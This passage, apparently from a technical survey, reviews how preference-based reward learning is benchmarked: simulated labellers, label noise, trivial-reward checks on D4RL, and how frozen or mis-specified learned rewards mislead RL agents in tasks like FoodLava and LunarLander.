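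B-Pref is also useful for testing single design choices. On Quadruped, asking about pairs on which copies of the reward model disagreed worked better than asking about random pairs, even though more of the answers were ties. Christiano and colleagues had asked more questions early in training, but Lee and colleagues found that on most tasks, asking more questions early or late was not much better than asking at a constant rate. They tested this only with the Oracle teacher.

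### The cost of wrong labels

The scores below come from Metcalf and colleagues, who followed the same design as Lee and colleagues but reported numbers instead of charts. Each score is an average over ten runs, and 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained on the ground-truth reward. Metcalf and colleagues call Stoc "Noisy".

| Task and number of labels | Algorithm | Oracle | Mistake | Noisy |
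|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Walker, 1,000 | PrefPPO | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PrefPPO | 1.1 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

With one label in ten reversed, PEBBLE lost about 40% of its score on Quadruped and half on Sweep Into. On Walker it lost 11%, which is less than the typical variation between runs. PrefPPO lost 19% on Quadruped and 8% on Walker.

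PrefPPO's higher scores appear to be relative to PPO on the ground-truth reward, while PEBBLE's are relative to SAC, which learns faster, so the higher scores do not make PrefPPO the better algorithm. Metcalf and colleagues left PrefPPO out of their image experiments because it had done poorly. They also averaged scores over all of training, so an agent that starts slowly gets a low score even if it ends up walking well, whereas Lee and colleagues compared the agents at the end of training.

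Part of PEBBLE's loss in performance may occur when the early phase ends. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the agent's performance dropped sharply at this point when 30% of the labels were wrong. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the early phase but resets its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. It then learns new estimates from a reward fitted to the faulty labels, which can undo what the agent had learned. Cheng and colleagues reduced the drop by also training the learned reward during the early phase, so that it did not start from random values.

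Their other remedy is a filter that drops labels that strongly contradict the current learned reward and reverses the most extreme ones. Such labels are more likely to be wrong because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on Walker with the Mistake teacher. They softened the labels, much as Christiano and colleagues had by assuming that 10% of labels were random, but the gain was marginal.

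### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test online methods on tasks like B-Pref's, often with an error-free simulated teacher. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used six Meta-World tasks, such as opening a door and closing a window. The teacher was a program that always preferred the segment with the higher ground-truth reward. PEBBLE, still a standard baseline, succeeded in 53% of attempts after a million steps, and adding the paper's method to it raised the rate to 86%.

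SENIOR selects pairs of clips in which the arm clearly moves, and moves in different directions, partly because people find such pairs easier to compare. The simulated teacher labels every pair correctly, so the simulated experiments cannot measure this benefit. The improvement in those experiments must come from something else, such as more informative pairs or the method's added reward for exploration.

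Offline methods more often use labels from people. Many of these studies take their trajectories from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour that has its own weaknesses as a test of learned rewards. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) added errors to human labels at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. Their method scores behaviour by its similarity to the preferred trajectories as a group rather than fitting individual comparisons. Its results were stable up to an error rate of 20%, while some competing methods lost as much as 73% of their score on particular datasets.

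*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined six D4RL walking and running datasets, two mazes and five Meta-World tasks. One hundred people labelled the walking, running and maze data, and ten labelled the Meta-World data. A separate test reversed an additional 10% to 30% of the labels. These three papers have a counterpart to only one of B-Pref's five imperfect teachers, Mistake, which makes random errors. Cheng and colleagues had also concentrated on Mistake, because it does the most damage and a solution to a hard problem may carry over to easier ones.

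### What simulated labels leave out

That expectation did not hold when Yuan and colleagues adapted the *RIME* filter to their fixed datasets. The filtered method lost about 2.5 points for each additional 10% of reversed labels, compared with 6.8 for a stronger model without a filter. But with the original human labels on Meta-World, the filtered method had lower success than a basic model on three of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues think the filter was discarding labels on ambiguous pairs, which carry useful information about where people see little difference. Cheng and colleagues had designed *RIME* for online learning, so the adaptation may account for some of the failure.

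People also disagree because they want different things. Yuan and colleagues kept the number of labelled pairs constant and varied how many people supplied the labels. A model with a single learned reward did much worse with 100 people than with ten, because it had to average conflicting standards. Their own model, which combines four learned rewards, scored about the same in both cases. On one dataset, one part of the model seemed to favour a steady gait and another forward progress. Labels from 100 copies of a B-Pref teacher would differ only by chance, since every copy uses the same ground-truth reward.

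A realistic error rate is unclear. Rajaram and colleagues cite error rates of 5% to 38% and disagreement between labellers of about 25%, mostly from research on language models. If two people err independently at the Mistake teacher's rate of 10%, they disagree on 18% of pairs. To disagree on 25%, each would have to err about 15% of the time, or less if some of the disagreement reflects different tastes.

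All six teachers judge a clip only by its summed rewards. Bewley and Lecue point out that people also consider what nearly happened and what seems likely to happen next, which fits the evidence for regret from the delivery task. People also tend to give extra weight to the most intense moments of an experience and to its end, and the Myopic teacher imitates only the extra weight on the end. To reduce this effect, Bewley and Lecue showed both clips side by side in an endless loop with no time limit.

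They also compared human and simulated labels on the same trajectories. In an online survey, 62 people each labelled ten pairs per task, giving about as many labels in total as the program had. On Pendulum and LunarLander, agents trained with the human labels scored only slightly below those trained with the program's. On FoodLava and RoboCar, where the program's labels had worked well, agents trained with the human labels did not do the task reliably. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because the algorithm could choose informative pairs for the program to label as it learned, while the survey used random pairs. Even so, the participants' ranking of the tasks by how hard it was to give feedback predicted which ones would fail.

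## Which reward structures make a test informative

An agent can score well on a benchmark even when its learned reward is useless. This happens when something else in the test, such as the recorded data or the rule for ending an episode, already leads to good behaviour. Good and bad reward-learning methods then get similar scores, so a researcher cannot use the test to choose between them.

### The trivial-reward check

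To check whether a task has this problem, researchers can train one agent on a *trivial reward*, which contains no information about the task, and another on the ground-truth reward. If both score about equally well, a high score on the task is not evidence that the learned reward is good.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this check on 17 D4RL datasets of recorded behaviour. They replaced every recorded reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained four offline algorithms on the altered data. The returns below are for one of the four, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. In Maze2D the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed place, in Flow it directs merging traffic, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper it makes a simulated robot run or hop forward. "Random", "medium"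 and "expert" describe the skill of the policy that produced the recordings.

| Dataset | Ground-truth reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Flow, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20% |
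| HalfCheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

The last column measures how much the reward matters:

degradation = max(G − H, 0) / (G − L)

G is the return with the ground-truth reward, and H and L are the highest and lowest of the other three returns in the row. For the medium maze, the degradation is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. On Hopper's medium data, the constant reward did better than the ground-truth reward, so the degradation is zero.

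Shin and colleagues set the pass mark at 20%. Five datasets passed: the two mazes, the merging traffic, HalfCheetah's random data and a kitchen task in which a robot arm moves objects. Two of these passes are doubtful, because HalfCheetah's printed returns work out at 19.98% and the kitchen scores, reported to one decimal place, are 0.3 for both the ground-truth reward and the zero reward.

A learned reward can look better than it is on a dataset that fails the check. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training with the ground-truth reward leads to 100, the constant reward scores 104 on Hopper's medium data. Rewards learned from simulated preference labels scored 89 to 94 there, depending on how the program chose the pairs, so their high scores are not evidence that they captured the task. On the medium maze, where the zero reward scores −11, the learned rewards ranged from 44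 to 86, so the choice of pairs seemed to matter a great deal.

Even there, three runs are too few for a fine ranking. Choosing pairs on which several copies of the learned reward disagreed scored 86 on average, compared with 72 for choosing pairs at random. With an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, the two were almost equal, at 91.4 and 90.6.

The result of the check also depends on the algorithm. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that all four algorithms did worse than a random policy on the medium maze when trained with either trivial reward. Hopper's random data passed the check in the 2021 version but failed it in 2023, when AWR scored 129.8 with the constant reward and 123.3 with the ground truth. Researchers therefore need to repeat the check with the algorithm they plan to use.

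### Why varied data helps

AWR copies the recorded actions but weights each one by exp(A/β), where β is a setting and A is the *advantage*, the return that followed the action minus the typical return from that state. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behavioural cloning and the agent does about as well as the recordings. The other algorithms also keep the agent close to the recorded actions, but in different ways.

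If the recordings come from an expert, copying them is enough to score well. In the 2021 version, the BCQ algorithm scored 94 on HalfCheetah's expert data with a zero reward, where 100 is the best result with the ground-truth reward. AWR's result on the same data is weaker evidence because its return was only 468 even with the ground-truth reward, compared with 4,096 on the medium data. It had failed to learn from the expert data whatever the reward.

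In Maze2D, the recordings show a ball travelling between randomly chosen places, so an agent that copies them wanders around the maze. The agent needs the reward to identify which parts of the recordings lead to the one location that counts in the test. Data from a random policy similarly makes the reward necessary, because it contains no skill to copy. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend random data and data from many tasks.

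A constant reward can still carry information about the task if some recordings end early. Suppose two recordings continue for 5 and 9 steps from the same state, and every step gives +1. The average return is 7, so the advantages are −2 and +2. With β = 1, AWR gives the longer recording e⁴ (about 55) times as much weight as the shorter one. If longer recordings also show better behavior, as when a robot's fall ends the episode, the agent learns the task even though the reward does not describe it. The EarlyTerm grid worlds test for the same bias in online learning.

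### Tasks that the recordings do not show

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that an agent cannot solve by copying. In one, the labeller wants the ball to reach its goal in the medium maze without crossing a region in the middle. After 25 actively chosen comparisons, the agent took the longer way round.

Another task uses an open maze whose recordings again show trips between random places. One of the researchers compared short segments and always preferred counter-clockwise movement. No recording contains a full orbit, but the agent learned to orbit the maze indefinitely by joining pieces of different trips. With different preference labels on the same recordings, agents learned to stay near the top or to trace the shape of a 2 or a Z.

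The third set of tasks uses CartPole, in which a cart carries a hinged pole. The data consist of 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps, none of which ends early. Agents learned three behaviours from them:

| Behaviour | Steps per trajectory in the data | Steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Swinging it round clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Swinging it round counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

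Training on opposite tasks with the same data automatically checks for trivial rewards, because a reward without task information cannot lead to clockwise swinging in one run and counter-clockwise in the other. It can also expose uneven learning. The two directions are mirror images and equally common in the data, so the gap between 128 and 190 probably comes from the learned rewards or the training.

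Open-ended tasks are harder to score. In a small user study, all six participants taught an agent to orbit, but the evidence for their success is that the paths look right. The medium maze has a ground-truth reward, so the study could report a return of 122.6 with human labels, compared with 134.6 with the true reward.

### The survival instinct

Some agents trained without a useful reward do better than the recordings they learned from, which copying cannot explain. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on three wrong rewards: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the ground-truth reward with its sign reversed. The scores below are for ATAC, an offline algorithm, on D4RL's scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "replay" data come from many policies of different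 skill.

| Hopper data | Ground truth | Zero | Random numbers | Reversed | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Medium, replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |

On the medium data, each wrong reward led to better performance than the true one. The robots in that data stayed up for 457 steps on average, while the agent with the zero reward nearly always stayed up for the full 1,000.

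Li and colleagues attribute this to *pessimism* in the algorithm combined with a bias in the data. An offline algorithm cannot try actions missing from the recordings, so it treats them as potentially bad. The agent learns to stay in recorded situations for the whole episode, a tendency they call the survival instinct. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the agent can stay in recorded situations only by hopping well.

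A simplified calculation shows how this can outweigh a reversed reward. Hopper's ground-truth reward includes about 1 point for each step the robot stays up, so the reversed reward gives −1 per step. If each later reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, staying up forever is worth −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. ATAC's settings allow estimates as low as −200 when the worst reward is −1. If the algorithm assigns −200 to the unrecorded situation after a fall, staying up is still the better choice.

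The effect disappears when the data lack the bias. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, and in most cases agents trained on them with wrong rewards did at best about as well as copying. Hopper's replay data contain many ways of staying up, some much better than others, so the agent needs the true reward to choose among them.

Some of the evidence is less clear. An algorithm called CQL almost always failed with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking task, but missing data may be the cause, rather than a greater dependence on the reward. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the recorded steps in which the robot falls. Removing those steps also lowered CQL's score on the medium walking data from 81 to 2 with the ground-truth reward. The researchers also used ground-truth scores to choose how pessimistic most of the agents should be, which gave some indirect help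 to the agents trained on wrong rewards.

Li and colleagues advise benchmark designers to train on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They calculate a dataset's bias by dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst score obtained with a wrong reward. A higher bias means that a good score depends less on the reward. If the best possible score is 100, Hopper's medium dataset has a bias of 100 / 8.5, or about 12, and its replay dataset has a bias of about 1.9.

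In June 2026, Yang and colleagues cited the survival instinct as their reason for avoiding D4RL. Most of their tests use 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with recordings of agents that had explored without a task reward. Copying these recordings is much less useful, but using them can make a test too hard. On the four Walker tasks, five earlier preference-learning methods averaged between 233 and 254 points out of a possible 1,000, so the tasks barely distinguished the methods. In a task where a point moves to a corner, Yang and colleagues' own method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right. They attribute the low score mainly to sparse data from that corner and too little preference information.

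### Dense, sparse and region-based rewards

A task can pass the trivial-reward check and still be a poor source of preference labels, because how much a learner can find out from one comparison depends on how the reward is spread over the states.

In a ten-by-ten grid with one goal cell, a program can search for the goal by comparing the rewards of two cells at a time, without errors. If the reward is *sparse*, with 1 point in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere, most comparisons are ties that rule out only two cells, and finding the goal can take 50 comparisons. If the reward is *dense* and falls steadily with distance from the goal, comparing two neighbouring cells shows on which side the goal lies. Four comparisons are then enough to find its column, and four more to find its row. This assumes that the program is built to use the link between reward and distance. A neural network that starts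 without this link needs more labels, but nearly every pair still provides information.

FoodLava's reward is *region-based*, meaning it is constant within each region. Two trajectories that stay in the neutral area, away from food and lava, tie at 0, so their label gives no information about where the food is. If a tie counts as half a preference for each trajectory, fitting pulls their learned returns together. In Yang and colleagues' loss, ties have no effect.

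The sizes of the regions determine what the learner finds first. If a program compares single positions drawn evenly from the whole maze, which is 30% lava and 4% food, the pairs divide as follows:

| Pair | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both in the same kind of region (tie) | 53% |
| One in lava, the other elsewhere | 42% |
| One in food, the other in the neutral area | 5% |

A learned reward that penalises the lava and treats everything else as equal would rank 89% of the untied pairs correctly. An agent trained on it would leave the lava but have no reason to go to the food. Its return would be close to 0, while a good agent gets about 140. A whole trajectory covers many positions, so pairs of trajectories tie less often than pairs of single positions, but the learner then has to infer which of the visited positions mattered.

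Region-based rewards are useful for studying partly correct rewards because a researcher can see which region the learner has missed. Errors are harder to notice with a dense reward, because a learned reward that is accurate in only half of the maze may still lead the agent in roughly the right direction from the other half.

Shin and colleagues suggest that comparisons suit tasks where the whole path matters, such as running, better than tasks where only the destination matters. Their scores fit this idea, with 114 on HalfCheetah's random data and 86 on the medium maze. But the HalfCheetah agent had about 200 labels and the maze agent had 15, so the number of labels may explain the difference, rather than the kind of task.

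### Rewards that mix means with ends

People comparing two clips from FoodLava's neutral area might not see a tie. The evidence for regret suggests that if the agent is moving towards the food in one clip, many would prefer that clip. Their labels would contain information about where the food is, but an algorithm that assumes people judge by summed reward may assign a reward to the approach instead of the food.

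Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a paper from the AAAI conference, show how much harm a small error of this kind can do. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- The common state gives 0 per step. "Move" takes the agent to the means state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- The means state gives −1 per step. "Move" takes the agent to the goal state, and "stay" keeps it there.
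- The goal state gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. In each cycle, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the means state and one in the goal state. It gets 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 in the means state instead of −1. Under this reward, the cycle gives 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the means state gives 5 per step. The best policy under the learned reward is to stay there forever, which gives −1 per step under the ground-truth reward, the worst possible.

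With ε = 0.1, the cycle takes only 12 steps and is worth 8.75 per step under the learned reward, so the agent keeps cycling and the same error does no harm. With ε = 0.01, any learned reward above 0.99 in the means state traps the agent.

Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and *value*, where the value of a state reflects the rewards an agent can expect from there on. The means state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. Up to a constant and a change of scale, the learned reward is then

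(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the share of value in the mixture. In the example with ε = 0.01, a β of just over 2% is enough to make the agent stay in the means state.

Preference learning can produce this mixture even when the labeller makes no mistakes. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of its last state. A learner may instead assume that people judge by summed reward alone. If such a learner sees only comparisons of single moves from the same starting state and has unlimited labels, the reward it learns for each state equals the state's value plus a constant. With longer segments, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

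This seems to contradict the finding by Knox and colleagues that mistaking regret for reward does limited harm. The main difference is that their learned function scores actions rather than states. In the example, an exact version of that function would give 0 for leaving the means state and −1.97 for staying, so the agent would leave. A reward that depends only on the state cannot distinguish these two actions. It therefore matters whether a benchmark lets the learned reward depend on the action.

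According to Marklund and colleagues, small errors of this kind are costly in environments with two properties:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Earlier research on learned rewards for Atari games contains an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, after which the game ends. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder, where it could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas it could finish the level only once.

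Many common test tasks lack the first property. In FoodLava, the agent can stay in the food and get +1 at every step, so a learned reward of 0.5 for standing nearby would not change the best policy in a long episode. RoboCar and Pendulum also let the agent remain in the best states. A benchmark with only such tasks would underestimate the damage from confusing means with ends. LunarLander is a better test because the landing bonus comes only once and the craft can hover near the pad for many steps.

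Designers often reward progress because a dense reward speeds up training. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 experiment in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving closer to a goal, and learned to circle the goal instead of reaching it. Moving away did not cancel the gain from approaching, so the agent could collect the reward repeatedly. LunarLander avoids this problem because the changes in its score S add up to zero whenever the craft returns to an earlier state.

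### Changing the environment to improve comparisons

In all of these tasks, the environment limits which comparisons are possible. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route of 100 metres or one of 150 metres, and both are paved. The person's label shows only that they prefer the shorter route. If a program changes the shorter route's surface to grass, the label shows whether avoiding grass is worth 50 extra metres to the person.

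Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, published in March, automate such changes. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and the distance on each surface, so the learner only has to find the weights. The program keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and chooses each comparison in four steps:

1. It picks settings for the environment.
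2. It draws several different sets of weights from the distribution and computes a good trajectory for each set.
3. It finds the pair of trajectories whose label would reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most.
4. It repeats these steps with other settings and shows the person the best pair overall.

Tung and colleagues tested this on three tasks, each with ten simulated users who had different preferences. The program could change the wind in a version of LunarLander, the positions of objects on a table where a robot arm carries coffee, and the surfaces of streets for a delivery robot. They measured accuracy as the correlation between learned and ground-truth rewards over a range of feature values. CRED reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 on the three tasks. A baseline that kept the environment fixed, modelled on the method of Christiano and colleagues, stopped improving at about 0.6.

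Changing the environment at random generally worked less well than searching for useful changes. The exception was the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. Those trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so they covered more combinations of features, but people found them harder to compare.

In a study with 25 people, who each made six comparisons per task, CRED reached a median correlation of 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the streets task, compared with 0.51 and 0.38 for the fixed environment. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. But they were told what to prefer, so the study shows how well the method recovers a known preference rather than one of their own.

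The list of features makes the problem easier than it is for a neural network, which may also reward features unrelated to the task. Correlation is an incomplete measure of success because an agent can perform poorly with a reward close to the ground truth, as the sparse grid in *MAVRL* showed. The search also takes a lot of computation because the program has to compute new trajectories for every environment it considers. It needs a simulator or another way to change the environment, which a fixed set of recordings cannot provide.

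## What happens when a partly correct reward is frozen early

The most direct evidence of harm from early freezing comes from four runs in which a person labelled an agent's behaviour as it trained. Bewley and Lecue made two runs in FoodLava, the maze with a food corner and a strip of lava, and two in LunarLander. The agent's ground-truth return fell as training continued when they froze the learned reward at episode 100, but the agent did well in both tasks when they froze it later. They concluded that the early freeze had come too soon. People can read the learned reward, so its errors are visible. But the runs differ in more than the time of the freeze, so the cause is harder to establish.

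### A reward made of boxes

Most learned rewards are neural networks, whose many internal numbers are hard for people to interpret. Bewley and Lecue used a *tree* instead, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one part of the state or action with a threshold. A small tree for FoodLava might test whether x ≥ 8 and, if so, whether y ≥ 8. These tests split the maze into three rectangles, and every position in a rectangle gets the same reward. With more than two state variables, the rectangles become higher-dimensional boxes. A researcher can draw the boxes, colour them by reward and lay the agent's path on top.

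The algorithm builds the tree in four steps:

1. **Scoring trajectories.** The person rates each pair of trajectories from 0 (the left one is much better) to 10 (the right one is much better). The algorithm converts each rating into a gap between two scores, from 0 for a rating of 5 to 1.28 for the strongest preference. It then finds the scores that fit all the gaps best.
2. **Sharing out the score.** It divides each trajectory's score equally among the trajectory's steps. The reward of a box is the average share of all the labelled steps inside it.
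3. **Splitting.** It tries every possible threshold and makes the split that most reduces the variation of the shares within boxes. It repeats this until there are 100 boxes.
4. **Pruning.** It undoes the splits one by one and keeps the tree that best balances a good fit to the labels against a small number of boxes.

The scoring step does its conversion with a normal curve instead of the Bradley–Terry formula. With Bradley–Terry, one mistaken label often reordered the whole ranking of trajectories.

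Sharing a trajectory's score equally among its steps can make a box too large. Suppose three labelled trajectories each spend 5 steps in a strip just below the food and then 100 steps in the food, with a share of 1.0 per step. The average share is 1.0 in both places, so a boundary between them wouldn't improve the fit. If a fourth trajectory stops in the strip for 100 steps with a share of 0.2 per step, and the other scores are left unchanged for simplicity, the strip's average drops to (15 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.2) / 115, or 0.30, while the food's average stays at 1.0. A split at the edge of the food then improves the fit considerably.

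To find that edge, the algorithm needs labels on trajectories that come close to the food without entering it. The way it chooses pairs helps, because it adds two standard deviations to each trajectory's estimated score and favours pairs with high totals. The person therefore tends to see behaviour whose score under the learned reward is high or uncertain. An agent that stops just below the food gets a high learned score, so the person is likely to see the mistake soon if labelling is still going on.

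### The labelling schedule

Each run had the usual budget of 600 labels. The person labelled a batch of pairs after every ten episodes until the freeze. If the freeze comes at episode n, the size of batch b is

600 × (100(2b − 1) − 10) / (n(n − 1))

rounded to a whole number. With a freeze at episode 100, the first batch has 600 × 90 / 9,900, or about 5 labels, and the tenth has 600 × 1,890 / 9,900, or about 115.

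The batches grow because a constant rate would favour early trajectories, which are available for comparison for more of the run. At a constant rate with a freeze at episode 100, a pair of trajectories from the first 11 episodes would be nine times as likely to get a label as a pair whose later member comes from episode 51. To prevent this, every pair in a batch includes at least one of the ten newest trajectories, and the batch size grows with the number of such pairs. All pairs would then have the same chance of a label if the algorithm did not favour promising ones. Christiano and colleagues did the opposite in their 2017 experiments, asking more questions early on.

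The same formula gives very different numbers of early labels depending on when the freeze is planned. The totals for the later freezes come from the charts that Bewley and Lecue published:

| Labels collected by | Freeze at episode 100 | Freeze at episode 190 | Freeze at episode 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Episode 50 | 149 | 42 | 17 |
| Episode 100 | 600 | 167 | 67 |
| Episode 150 | – | 375 | 150 |
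| Episode 190 | – | 600 | 241 |
| Episode 300 | – | – | 600 |

If the reward is frozen at episode 300, the formula gives 66 labels by episode 100, or 67 after each batch is rounded. The other 533 labels are for comparisons that include later behaviour.

Delaying the freeze also has a drawback, because spreading the same number of labels over more trajectories makes each trajectory's score less certain. With 600 labels, each trajectory appears in 12 comparisons on average if there are 100 trajectories, but only four if there are 300.

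The size of the last batch matters too, because the algorithm updates the reward with those labels and then freezes it, and nobody sees how the agent responds. If the reward is frozen at episode 100, the last batch contains 19% of all the labels, so the final update can change the reward a lot. If it is frozen at episode 300, the last batch contains 39 labels, or 6.5% of the total.

### Freezing at episode 100

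One of the two authors gave all the labels, pressing a key for each rating. After the freeze at episode 100, the agent trained for another 300 episodes in FoodLava and another 100 in LunarLander. In both tasks, it quickly reached a high return under the learned reward, but its ground-truth return gradually fell after the freeze. Bewley and Lecue chart the fall but do not give its size.

In FoodLava, the box with the highest reward surrounded the food but extended beyond it. The agent learned to go to the box and sometimes stopped before reaching the food.

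To see why the learned return does not reveal this, suppose that the box covers x ≥ 8 and y ≥ 7.5, while the food starts at y = 8. The highest reward in the learned tree was 1.25 per step. An agent takes 50 steps to reach the box from the neutral area and stays there for the remaining 150. The returns for those 150 steps depend on where it stops:

| Where the agent stops | Learned return | Ground-truth return |
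|---|---|---|
| In the food, at y = 8.5 | 187.5 | 150 |
| Just outside, at y = 7.8 | 187.5 | 0 |

A fifth of this box lies outside the food, and an agent coming from below reaches that part first. Once inside the box, it earns no more learned reward by going further. If it stops before reaching the food in one episode out of three, its average ground-truth return falls from 150 to 100 while its learned return stays the same.

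The example also suggests why the fall was gradual. An agent that still moves erratically often reaches the food by chance. As it improves, it moves more directly to the box and has less reason to explore the rest of the box. Bewley and Lecue do not test this explanation.

In LunarLander, the learned reward was high whenever the craft's height was close to zero, whatever its vertical speed. The agent kept falling fast as it approached the ground, and the simulation counted the impact as a crash.

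A reward for low height can favour crashing. Suppose it gives 1 point for each step near the ground in a 300-step episode. A craft that dives to the ground in 60 steps collects 240 points, while one that descends carefully in 120 steps collects 180. Under the true reward, the crash loses 100 points and the safe landing earns 100.

The fixed episode length makes this error worse. In the standard version of LunarLander, a crash ends the episode, so the craft earns no further reward. Bewley and Lecue switched off that rule to give all episodes the same length, which let a crashed craft keep collecting reward for its low height.

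Height probably seemed to explain the person's early choices well. When most attempts drift away from the pad, those that reach the ground near it look better, even if they hit the ground hard. Speed becomes the main difference between trajectories only once the craft regularly reaches the ground.

### Freezing at episodes 190 and 300

After seeing these failures, Bewley and Lecue reran both tasks with the same number of labels and the same total length of training. They froze the reward at episode 300 of 400 in FoodLava and at episode 190 of 200 in LunarLander. This time the ground-truth return did not fall after the freeze, and the agent did almost as well as one trained on the ground-truth reward.

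The learned rewards were also different. In FoodLava, the box with the highest reward was much smaller and stayed within the food region, so the agent had to enter the food to get it. In LunarLander, the tree gave positive rewards for descending slowly and negative rewards for falling faster than 0.55 simulator units. The agent slowed near the ground and landed softly.

The charts in the published paper show how many boxes the trees had at three points in each run:

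| Task | Episode | Labels so far | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava | 60 | 24 | 17 |
| FoodLava | 180 | 216 | 10 |
| FoodLava | 300 | 600 | 9 |
| LunarLander | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| LunarLander | 100 | 167 | 16 |
| LunarLander | 190 | 600 | 12 |

The FoodLava tree had 17 boxes at episode 60, when the person had given only 24 labels, so many of those boxes must have reflected chance differences between a few trajectories. The number of boxes later fell, and large changes became rarer. A stable number of boxes doesn't show that the reward is ready to freeze, because the edges of the boxes, which were what mattered in FoodLava, can move without changing the total.

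### Whether the early freeze was the cause

The runs are good evidence that a frozen, partly correct reward can mislead an agent. The errors in the boxes match the errors in the behaviour, and the agent earned a high return under the learned reward, so the reinforcement learning algorithm probably did not fail. The runs are weaker evidence that freezing early caused the errors in the reward and that freezing later prevented them.

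The frozen phases had very different lengths:

| Task | Freeze | Frozen episodes | Ground-truth return after the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava | Episode 100 | 300 | Fell |
| FoodLava | Episode 300 | 100 | No decline |
| LunarLander | Episode 100 | 100 | Fell |
| LunarLander | Episode 190 | 10 | No decline |

Since the decline was gradual, a shorter frozen phase might have ended before the decline became visible. This is a serious problem in LunarLander, where the agent learns from a memory of its last 20,000 steps. Ten episodes of 300 steps replace only 15% of that memory, while the 100 frozen episodes after the earlier freeze were enough to replace all of it. The comparison is more reasonable in FoodLava because 100 episodes of 200 steps replace the whole memory once.

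However, a shorter frozen phase cannot explain why the boxes were better after a later freeze. The smaller food box and the speed threshold must have come from the labelling phase, so the better rewards support Bewley and Lecue's explanation more strongly than the lack of a decline does.

These results could still be due to chance, because there was only one run for each task and freezing time. Bewley and Lecue chose the later freezes because the earlier runs had failed, so the relevant probability is that two further runs both succeed. If timing had no effect and a quarter of all runs failed at random, that probability would be 0.75², or 56%. If half of all runs failed at random, it would still be 25%.

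The labeller's behaviour may also have changed. An author who had just seen one agent stop short of the food and another crash would know which mistakes to look for, and could have penalised them more consistently. Bewley and Lecue write that their participants had no direct knowledge of the ground-truth reward, but this is hard to accept for this participant in FoodLava, because the two authors had designed the task and its reward.

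*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a larger study, suggests that much depends on the labeller. It reused feedback from 50 people who had rated agents in three visual games as the agents trained. The feedback lasted 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes each in a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The agents then trained for 15 or 50 minutes on a learned reward, without further feedback. Ji and Chen turned each person's ratings into preferences by comparing moments at most a few seconds apart, and fitted a separate reward for each person.

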